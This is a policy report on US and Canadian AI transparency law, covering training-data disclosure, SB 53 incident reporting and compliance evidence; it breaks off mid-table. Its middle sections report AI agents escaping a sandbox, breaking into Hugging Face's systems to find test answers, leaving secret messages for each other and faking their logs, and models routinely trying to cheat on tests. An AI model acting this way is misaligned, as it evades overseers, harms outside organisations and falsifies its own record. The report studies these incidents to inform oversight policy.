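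Developers' reports on models they use internally go only to the Office of Emergency Services, which may protect the reporting requirement from a free-speech challenge. *What you don't know can hurt you*, from the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, interprets the Oregon decision as applying strict scrutiny to reports made to the government only when they demand a political or ideological statement. That would also explain why X Corp. won even though its reports went to the attorney general. If this interpretation is right, a requirement to report confidentially on a dangerous model is more likely to survive a challenge than a requirement to report publicly.

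### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. xAI argues that California has shown no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the summaries "classic commercial speech". Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Smith had the same worry in *X Corp.* By 28 November the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the case in his court, and developers must still post their summaries.

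xAI now calls itself SpaceXAI, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why people who care little about training data are following its case. If the appeals court applied strict scrutiny in a broad ruling, it could undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as well. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing, and a law may be of little use if courts suspend it for a year while models change. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the suit, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low".

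Supporters of AB 2013 also appeal to the purpose of the First Amendment. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who argues that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the public benefits from accurate information. A rule that adds accurate information serves that purpose. The Knight Institute, which exists to defend free speech, makes the same argument in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The argument is persuasive for requiring developers to disclose the number of data points in a dataset, but it doesn't answer Judge Forrest, because many accurate facts about a company would interest somebody.

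### Information that is dangerous to publish

Some information about AI would help criminals more than it would help anyone hold a company to account. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. The statement named no algorithms and left out the methods, because anyone who could reproduce the work might be able to read other people's secrets.

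Forcing the companies to publish everything would have been reckless in this case. Security researchers have long told the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. But secrecy also hurts defenders. A hospital's technicians could not learn from the statement which of their systems to replace first, although the companies did say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

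The episode supports withholding a method but gives little reason to hide that the method exists. The public learned that the weaknesses were real, and *The Record* reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, considered the discovery valid, so readers didn't have to rely entirely on two companies with an interest in impressing them.

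However, the companies chose to tell the government. SB 53's incident reporting rules would not clearly have required them to report the discovery, since finding a weakness is different from causing harm with it. A company can also cite security to hide something merely embarrassing. Readers of a redacted document cannot tell whether it conceals the details of a weapon or a failed safety test, so someone outside the company has to see the unredacted version.

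### Compliance costs and conflicting state rules

Disclosure also takes staff time, and AB 2013 makes no allowance for company size. If a summary took 40 hours of work at $150 an hour, it would cost $6,000, and a company that made ten substantial updates a year would spend $60,000. That expense would matter far more to a start-up with five employees than to OpenAI. A start-up that built its product by adapting another company's model might also not know what the original training data contained. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers.

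xAI can hardly plead poverty. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a report that valued the company at $1.25 trillion after its merger with SpaceX, and xAI already publishes reports on its models. For a company of that size, the more serious complaint is that it must answer to several states at once. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "growing tension" in how the United States governs AI, and xAI has taken its objections beyond California. In April 2026 it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

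Much of what companies call conflict between states is duplication. New York's deadline for incident reports is usually shorter than California's, for example, so a developer that reports to both states by New York's deadline normally meets both. Illinois adds an audit requirement, and California's law does not prevent a developer from meeting it. Differences in definitions are more troublesome, because lawyers must decide for each state whether the same event counts as an incident. A real conflict would arise if one state required a developer to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

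Congress could replace this patchwork with a federal law that pre-empts, or displaces, state laws on the same subject. The draft Great American AI Act, which could conflict with some of California's proposals, would do this for three years. The argument for pre-emption is reasonable. A model trained in one state is sold in all of them, and the federal government has intelligence agencies that can judge a weapons risk better than California's emergency office can. A single report to one expert body could also be cheaper for developers and more useful to officials.

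Whether pre-emption improves disclosure depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress enacted equivalent duties, developers would write fewer reports and the public would lose little. If it only removed the state duties, developers could withhold for three years what they must now disclose. That is a long time in this field, since Newsom signed SB 53 less than 15 months before Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to overhaul it. A national law wouldn't end the free-speech dispute, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as California.

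### A summary for the public and the detail for an official

Graded disclosure would answer several of these objections. The public gets a summary, while a regulator or court gets the detail under a duty of confidence. Oregon's drug-price law works roughly like this, and so does SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that can reduce the risk of a takings claim. The EU's Court of Justice similarly lets a court or authority examine a claimed trade secret and decide how much to reveal.

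If this approach were applied to AB 2013, a developer might state publicly that it had licensed a collection of technical manuals and scraped a large number of websites. A rival looking for an archive to license would learn very little from this. A state official could see the names of the collections and the rules engineers used to clean them. An illustrator who suspected that a developer had copied her drawings could ask the official to check, and a judge in a copyright case could let her lawyers search the data on condition that they told nobody else.

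Giving the state a longer version of the disclosure would not make disclosure cheaper, since the developer has to prepare two versions and the state has to employ someone who can understand the longer one. It also creates a collection of secrets that thieves would want. If an official leaked a dataset's name, the company might lose a few months' advantage, but a leaked method for breaking encryption could do enormous damage. The most dangerous details may therefore belong with a specialist security agency, and some may be safer if the official inspects them at the company and takes no copy.

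The harder problem is who writes the summary. METR could see what Anthropic's public risk report left out about the speed-up in the company's research because it had also read the private version. A graded disclosure system needs an outside reader who sees both versions and can make the company correct a misleading summary.

It also needs some way to move information from the confidential version to the public one. Oregon's law includes an exception that lets officials publish a trade secret when the public interest requires it, while SB 53 keeps trade secrets out of the state's public reports. Developers would resist an exception like Oregon's, which the drug makers challenged in court before the state had used it. But without one, an official who found a serious danger in the redacted pages of a safety framework might be able to tell other officials but not the people at risk.

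## Do the rules ask for the information that matters?

Officials can warn people about a danger only if they hear of it. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, but a more basic problem is that it apparently didn't require OpenAI to report the most alarming AI incident of summer 2026 at all. California's training data law, AB 2013, makes developers describe their datasets, but usually in terms too general to answer people's questions about them.

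### How the Hugging Face incident became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and put them in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on the models reached the internet anyway and, without being told to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

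Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published a first account of what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident".

That account left out a good deal. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that within days Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI a seven-point update. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August, the same day as METR and Redwood's narrower inquiry into the agents' behaviour.

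OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dated the start of events almost two months earlier than previously reported. According to the account, one of the company's teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and getting internet access it should not have had. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

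Meanwhile, OpenAI's first disclosure had prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 logs of earlier tests, and it found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were offline. The models discovered they were online but still believed they were in an exercise, and the real organisations had names much like those of the made-up targets. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, told California legislators on 10 August that the company had halted its testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside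 group to review the cases. For the time being, it was running only evaluations without open internet access.

Meta disclosed a similar incident. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in early September to another incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

These disclosures depended heavily on one another. OpenAI went public five days after its victim did, and Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had gone public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that other developers' silence didn't prove that they had had no similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed such incidents.

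### The four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the definition to the Hugging Face break-in. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
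- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, which means mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.

None of these fits. The third comes closest, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but nobody was physically injured.

The fourth category, which doesn't require an injury, covers incidents in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

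When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had evaded its restrictions, but software can do that by trying every available way to finish a task, without hiding anything. By the end of August the evidence of deception was much stronger. Mission Local, summarising METR's findings, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other. It also reports that they faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to explain innocently.

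KQED took the exclusion for evaluations to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI had designed the test to measure how well models completed set hacking tasks in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. The August account strengthens their reading, because the agents began leaving each other messages in May during training runs, which were not evaluations.

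The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The incident arguably met it, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think that an intrusion with limited financial harm falls far short of that threshold. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, so greater hacking skill may not be enough to meet the condition. The Act also does not specify a baseline from which the risk must have increased.

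They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of California's Office of Emergency Services, was more definite. He said at the hearing on 10 August that the incident had not met SB 53's threshold. According to the CalMatters transcript, he also said that what the public knew came from voluntary disclosure, not from a legal duty to report.

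### Evidence that comes after the report

Earlier in the same hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI had said that he couldn't definitively classify the incident under the law until the company finished investigating. So an official ruled out a duty to report while the company that would have had to report was still unsure of the facts. The public learned about the faked logs 16 days later. Snow's office may have known more than it revealed, since it was in touch with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had not gotten that information through SB 53.

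Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident only if it involved deception and demonstrated increased risk, but establishing either often takes an investigation. Incident reports should start that investigation. Instead, the developer must reach its conclusions first, because the report has to explain why the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A company in doubt can decide that the incident doesn't qualify, and the state can hardly correct that decision if it never learns of the incident.

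The deadline has a similar weakness. A developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, but the text in AGORA doesn't specify who in the company has to discover it. If the law had covered unauthorised internet access, and the period had started when OpenAI's team noticed it in late May, the report would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the agents got into Hugging Face. Officials might not have understood the incident's importance any better than OpenAI's leaders did, but a question from the state could have made someone senior at OpenAI look into it.

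Even if an incident qualified, officials would learn little from the report, which needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

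Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about a case like this one: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how long the company took to notice. OpenAI answered several of these questions in its August account. For example, it reported that its alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. But OpenAI decided when to answer and how fully.

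The narrow definition was a deliberate compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes to the bill that addressed opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Without the requirement of death or injury, the loss-of-control category would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. The concession may have looked minor in September 2025, because nobody had yet publicly confirmed that a frontier model had broken into another company by itself.

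### Proposals to widen the trigger

Arnold and Llerena would define a reportable event by what the government or the public could learn from it. Developers would report behaviour that was unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that revealed a failure of safety or security. Loss of control and theft of a model would count even if nobody was harmed. Arnold and Llerena think a broad trigger is reasonable when the report is short, but would use narrower triggers for more burdensome disclosures. A company still dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later. They also want an agency to have the power to refine the definition and demand more information.

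On 21 August 2026, OpenAI also called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The emphasis on monitoring is sensible because developers can only report incidents they have noticed.

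The proposals differ most on events that do no obvious damage to another company. The table applies the definitions to three events from 2026 and to a hypothetical case in which a model sends the police a false tip about a murder.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable | Reportable |
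| Unauthorised messages and internet access at OpenAI in May | Probably not | Unclear, since the first signs were inside OpenAI | Reportable as a security failure |
| Anthropic's three cases from test logs | Probably not | Probably | Reportable |
| False tip to the police (hypothetical) | Not reportable | Probably not | Probably, as unexpected behaviour |

OpenAI's definition covers the incident that embarrassed the company, but it might miss the earlier warning signs. It also does little to protect people whom a model harms without stealing anything, such as someone falsely accused of murder in a tip.

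Some critics suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argues that compulsory monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He accepts that the protections may be necessary anyway. The cost of continuous monitoring is a good reason to require it only of the largest developers, but a weaker reason to excuse a smaller one from sending a short notice after its model breaks into somebody's server.

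A broader list of incidents would also leave some models out. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents that involve models below its computing threshold. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's three cases was not a frontier model, and suggested that legislators consider whether the threshold is still right.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He may be right, because SB 1047 covered incidents in which a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have raised much the same doubt as they can under SB 53. Wiener had been more positive about SB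 53 in July, when he told KQED that it was still strong.

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the law's limited reporting trigger, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable for ordinary crime, since the office doesn't need a report on frontier AI when a thief steals an OpenAI employee's laptop. But attacks by a company's model are easy to distinguish from attacks on the company, and only attacks by the model give officials information about what models do.

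Governor Newsom's office added that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true, because the yearly review that the Act requires from the Department of Technology covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies fall under the law. It doesn't cover which incidents count, so changing that would take a new law such as AB 1. Nine days after Mission Local published the reply, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed.

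### Matching training-data disclosures to their aims

The law requires every developer to disclose something about its training data, but it is unclear whether anyone can use that information. Shen and colleagues start with what people want to achieve and work out what disclosure they would need. They distinguish describing a dataset from giving access to it. A description covers what the data contains and how the developer obtained it. Access can mean searching for a particular item, examining a sample or seeing everything. AB 2013 requires only a description.

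| Aim | What someone may want to know | Disclosure needed | What AB 2013 requires | What EU law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Whether a developer trained on her own information | A way to search the data | Whether the datasets include personal information | Organisations that collect personal data from someone must tell that person what it is for |
| Copyright | Whether a developer used her book | A way to search the data | Whether copyright protects any of the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed it | A general summary of the data and a policy for complying with copyright law |
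| Data quality | Whether the data represents the people a system will judge | A large random sample, or all the data | The sources of the data and how the developer cleaned it | For high-risk systems, "sufficiently representative" data and records of how the developer handled it |

On privacy, AB 2013 could in principle help someone who wants to avoid every product trained on personal data. Someone who only wants to know about her own data has no tool to search for it, and questioning the model can't replace one. A model may have memorised her address without ever reproducing it, so she learns very little if it fails to recite it.

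An author has a similar problem, because a developer can truthfully disclose that its data includes copyrighted works without telling her whether her novel is one of them. A search tool would help, but finding a famous opening line in the data wouldn't prove that the developer had copied the whole book, since many reviews and essays quote such lines. Finding several obscure pages would be much better evidence. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, though, even proof that the data includes her novel might not entitle her to anything.

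Search tools could also expose trade secrets. A rival might submit thousands of titles to work out which archives a developer had used. A developer could limit this risk by letting people search only for material they can show is theirs, or by having a trusted outsider run the searches. Either arrangement would cost more than posting a summary, but authors could find out whether their work was used.

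AB 2013 does better on data quality. A customer can learn something about how a developer improved its data from a description of the data's sources and cleaning. Checking whether the data is representative requires more. Suppose a hiring tool was trained on 10 million past applications, 2% of them from people over 60. An auditor who drew a random sample of 10,000 could estimate that share to within about 0.3 percentage points without seeing the rest. But the auditor has to draw the sample, because a company could easily choose a flattering one.

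Even complete access to the data wouldn't show whether the tool treats older applicants fairly. Shen and colleagues point out that engineers can correct for an unrepresentative dataset by giving some examples more weight during training. A developer can also start with representative data and still produce a biased system. A regulator checking for discrimination would learn more from error rates for each age group, which AB 2013 doesn't require. More detail about training data would help an author find out whether her book was used, but would do little for an applicant who thinks the software marked her down because of her age.

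### Useful reports or noise

Many of the faults in a training-data rule can be found by comparing its aims with the disclosures it requires. It is harder to judge how broad an incident-reporting rule should be from its text alone, because that depends on what developers would actually send. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they list how to triage reports among the state's early choices. Triage would matter more if the rule covered a wide range of incidents.

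The disclosures of 2026 suggest that serious cases are still rare. Anthropic reported three cases in 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. OpenAI's update of 28 July described only "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed login details, and nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. But the companies counted the cases themselves, and the German website later became public through the press.

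A trigger covering all unexpected behaviour would catch far more. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every such attempt, officials would receive many nearly identical notices. A rule could avoid much of this by covering only behaviour that affected someone outside the company or got past a barrier meant to contain the model. Arnold and Llerena also expect reporting some kinds of event to matter less once people understand them well, which is one reason they want an agency to be able to adjust the definition.

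The number of reports alone may not be a big problem if they are short. If developers sent 2,000 a year and an official spent an hour on each, reading them would be roughly one full-time job. The danger is that the official would miss an important one, as OpenAI's leaders did in July.

After a year of wider reporting, a legislature could count how many notices led officials to ask a further question, warn another company or propose a change to the rules. If hardly any did, the reporting trigger would be too wide. The legislature could also count the serious incidents that officials first learned about from a victim or a journalist, as happened with Hugging Face and the German website. If that number stayed high, either the trigger would still be too narrow or companies would be ignoring it.

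Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search, and a company that feared a penalty for each discovery might search less. Legislators could also check whether developers reviewed fewer logs after the rule took effect. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would reduce the temptation to search less. Arnold and Llerena's suggestion would too, by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody is punished for finding a fault.

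California's first annual incident report, due in January 2027, will not settle this question, because it will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. A nearly empty report could mean that little went wrong, or that a lot went wrong below the reporting threshold.

AB 1 could provide a better test. If California widened its definition while New York and Illinois kept theirs, the same developers would report under both definitions. Officials could then compare the reports to see what the additional California ones contained, and whether any of them gave early warning of an incident that officials in the other two states learned about only after someone had been harmed.

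## Do developers disclose what is required, and is it true?

A wider definition of a reportable incident would help only if developers sent the reports and told the truth in them. Laws on frontier AI are too new to provide much evidence of whether they do. But companies have published information about their models voluntarily for years, and some employers in New York City have had to publish audits of their hiring software since 2023.

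### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 figures appear in the California Report, is the most systematic record of voluntary disclosure. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Stanford and other universities choose 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company could make public. They give the company a point for each indicator it discloses adequately. The indicators cover how the company made the model, including its five largest sources of licensed data, as well as the model's abilities and risks and what happens after release. The researchers discuss the results with the companies, which can clarify their practices or publish more.

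| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected what was already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the other six |

In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a very good one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask them harder questions than someone using a chatbot at home would.

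Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the transparency scores of Mistral and Meta fell the most, from 55 to 18 and from 60 to 31 respectively. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points.

The drop in the average from 58 to about 40 exaggerates how much more secretive the industry became. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores averaged 21.5. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

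Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted for the 2024 edition agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did for the 2025 edition. In their 2024 reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's improvement. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of its five-point fall.

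Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published figures for its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

A high score doesn't show that a company's information is true, because the researchers work from what companies publish or submit. Even a true figure can mislead. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A developer could honestly report that its model answered 90% of a test correctly, and readers would not know how many of the answers the model had already seen.

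The latest edition of the index that Stanford CRFM lists is from December 2025. California's laws on safety frameworks and training data took effect in January 2026, so the index can't yet show whether mandatory disclosure has reversed the decline.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City required disclosure about some hiring software well before California's laws took effect. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test them each year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tools.

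In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers, much as an applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These low figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that has published no audit may not use a tool at all, may use one the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

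The few audits that employers published were mostly favourable. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from one group with how often it selects people from the group it favours most. If a tool recommended 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women would be 0.75. Most hiring software may pass this test, but an employer with a bad result could also conclude that the law didn't cover its tool and publish nothing, in which case the public would see mainly the good results.

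The city could have investigated further than the students but rarely did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The city's helpline misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Complaints are a poor way to enforce a notice requirement anyway, since an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to think anything is missing.

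### Canada's AI register

Governments also leave things out when they describe their own AI. In November 2025, Canada published a register of 409 AI systems in use or in development at 42 federal organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined every entry and found much more information about what the systems were for than about how officials worked with them.

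About 24% of the entries didn't specify what data the system used. Few described how staff learned to interpret the results or recognise mistakes. Some entries presented the system as an experiment, but many didn't indicate that its output could be wrong, even when the system was used to classify or summarise documents.

One of the most consequential systems in the register is a search tool that helps border officers identify high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. But its entry barely indicates how officers review the tool's warnings. A wrongly flagged traveller couldn't learn from the register whether an officer must act on a warning or may ignore it.

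Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments, though federal policy requires them for automated decision systems. They cite a separate study in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa and permit applications, doesn't appear in the register under that name.

These gaps have different causes. The register has a field for data sources, so a department that left it vague gave an incomplete answer. The fields that Das and colleagues list don't include staff training, so a department could omit it and still complete the form. They studied only the register's wording, and a department may train its staff well without mentioning it there. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and, as with Local Law 144, the public can't tell whether those missing from the register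 have no AI systems or have failed to report them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

With a safety framework, the company both writes the rules and reports on whether it followed them. The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 depended on what OpenAI's own framework meant.

OpenAI calls this document its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity, it is supposed to apply several protections, including safeguards against misalignment if it uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or hiding what it can do.

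On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the report on its new coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The company wasn't sure the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, argued that the High rating alone required the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s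 new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied.

OpenAI's reading is reasonable as a safety policy. A model that can find a security flaw but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to sabotage research or escape. But a company shouldn't be able to settle the meaning of a binding promise on the day it releases the product it covers. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording beforehand.

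OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. For long-range autonomy, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests, relied on substitutes and its experts' judgment, and concluded that the model hadn't shown the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use, but it wrote that it did so after the fact and that this would not have been an adequate safeguard against the risks of such use.

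There was no public ruling on who was right. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's argument about autonomy was harder to make for the models behind the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, because those models reportedly worked by themselves for days. Critics argued that they had reached Critical, the framework's highest rating. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

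A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks "of all severity levels" on many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that a plain reading would put the models over the threshold. But he acknowledged that the phrase about severity was open to dispute, since the agents might have needed to show they could also exploit more serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control of a whole operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating and promised a technical report after finishing its review.

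Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the break-in, and the statement doesn't name the other, a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was announcing that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a newer model not involved in the break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and called Astra the first model to receive it, which implies that the unreleased model from July had not.

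OpenAI may have been right that the break-in fell short of the threshold. Breaking into one company doesn't show that a model can attack many well-defended systems, and Hugging Face may have been less well defended than the systems the framework describes. But neither post explains why the break-in fell short. OpenAI was much more informative about Astra, which had built a complete attack on a secure browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. Publishing comparable results for the July models would have let outside experts judge the rating.

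OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the incident and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. It took some of the precautions expected after a Critical rating without agreeing that the July models deserved it. When it first suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused the internal activities that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. A critic could object that this didn't halt development, and OpenAI could reply that it had already specified the controls the framework demanded. The public release followed quickly, on 3 September, with the Critical rating at the top of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

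California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that the company both endangered and misled the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office had served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit includes a claim about deceptive safety statements (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), so a court may eventually have to decide whether some of OpenAI's assurances were true.

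### Promises at Google, xAI and Anthropic

Critics accuse other companies besides OpenAI of bending their own rules. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the Midas Project's complaints about three of them. The group campaigns for stricter oversight, so its choice of cases isn't neutral, but it also records how the companies replied.

| Developer | Promise | What happened | The company's explanation |
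|---|---|---|---|
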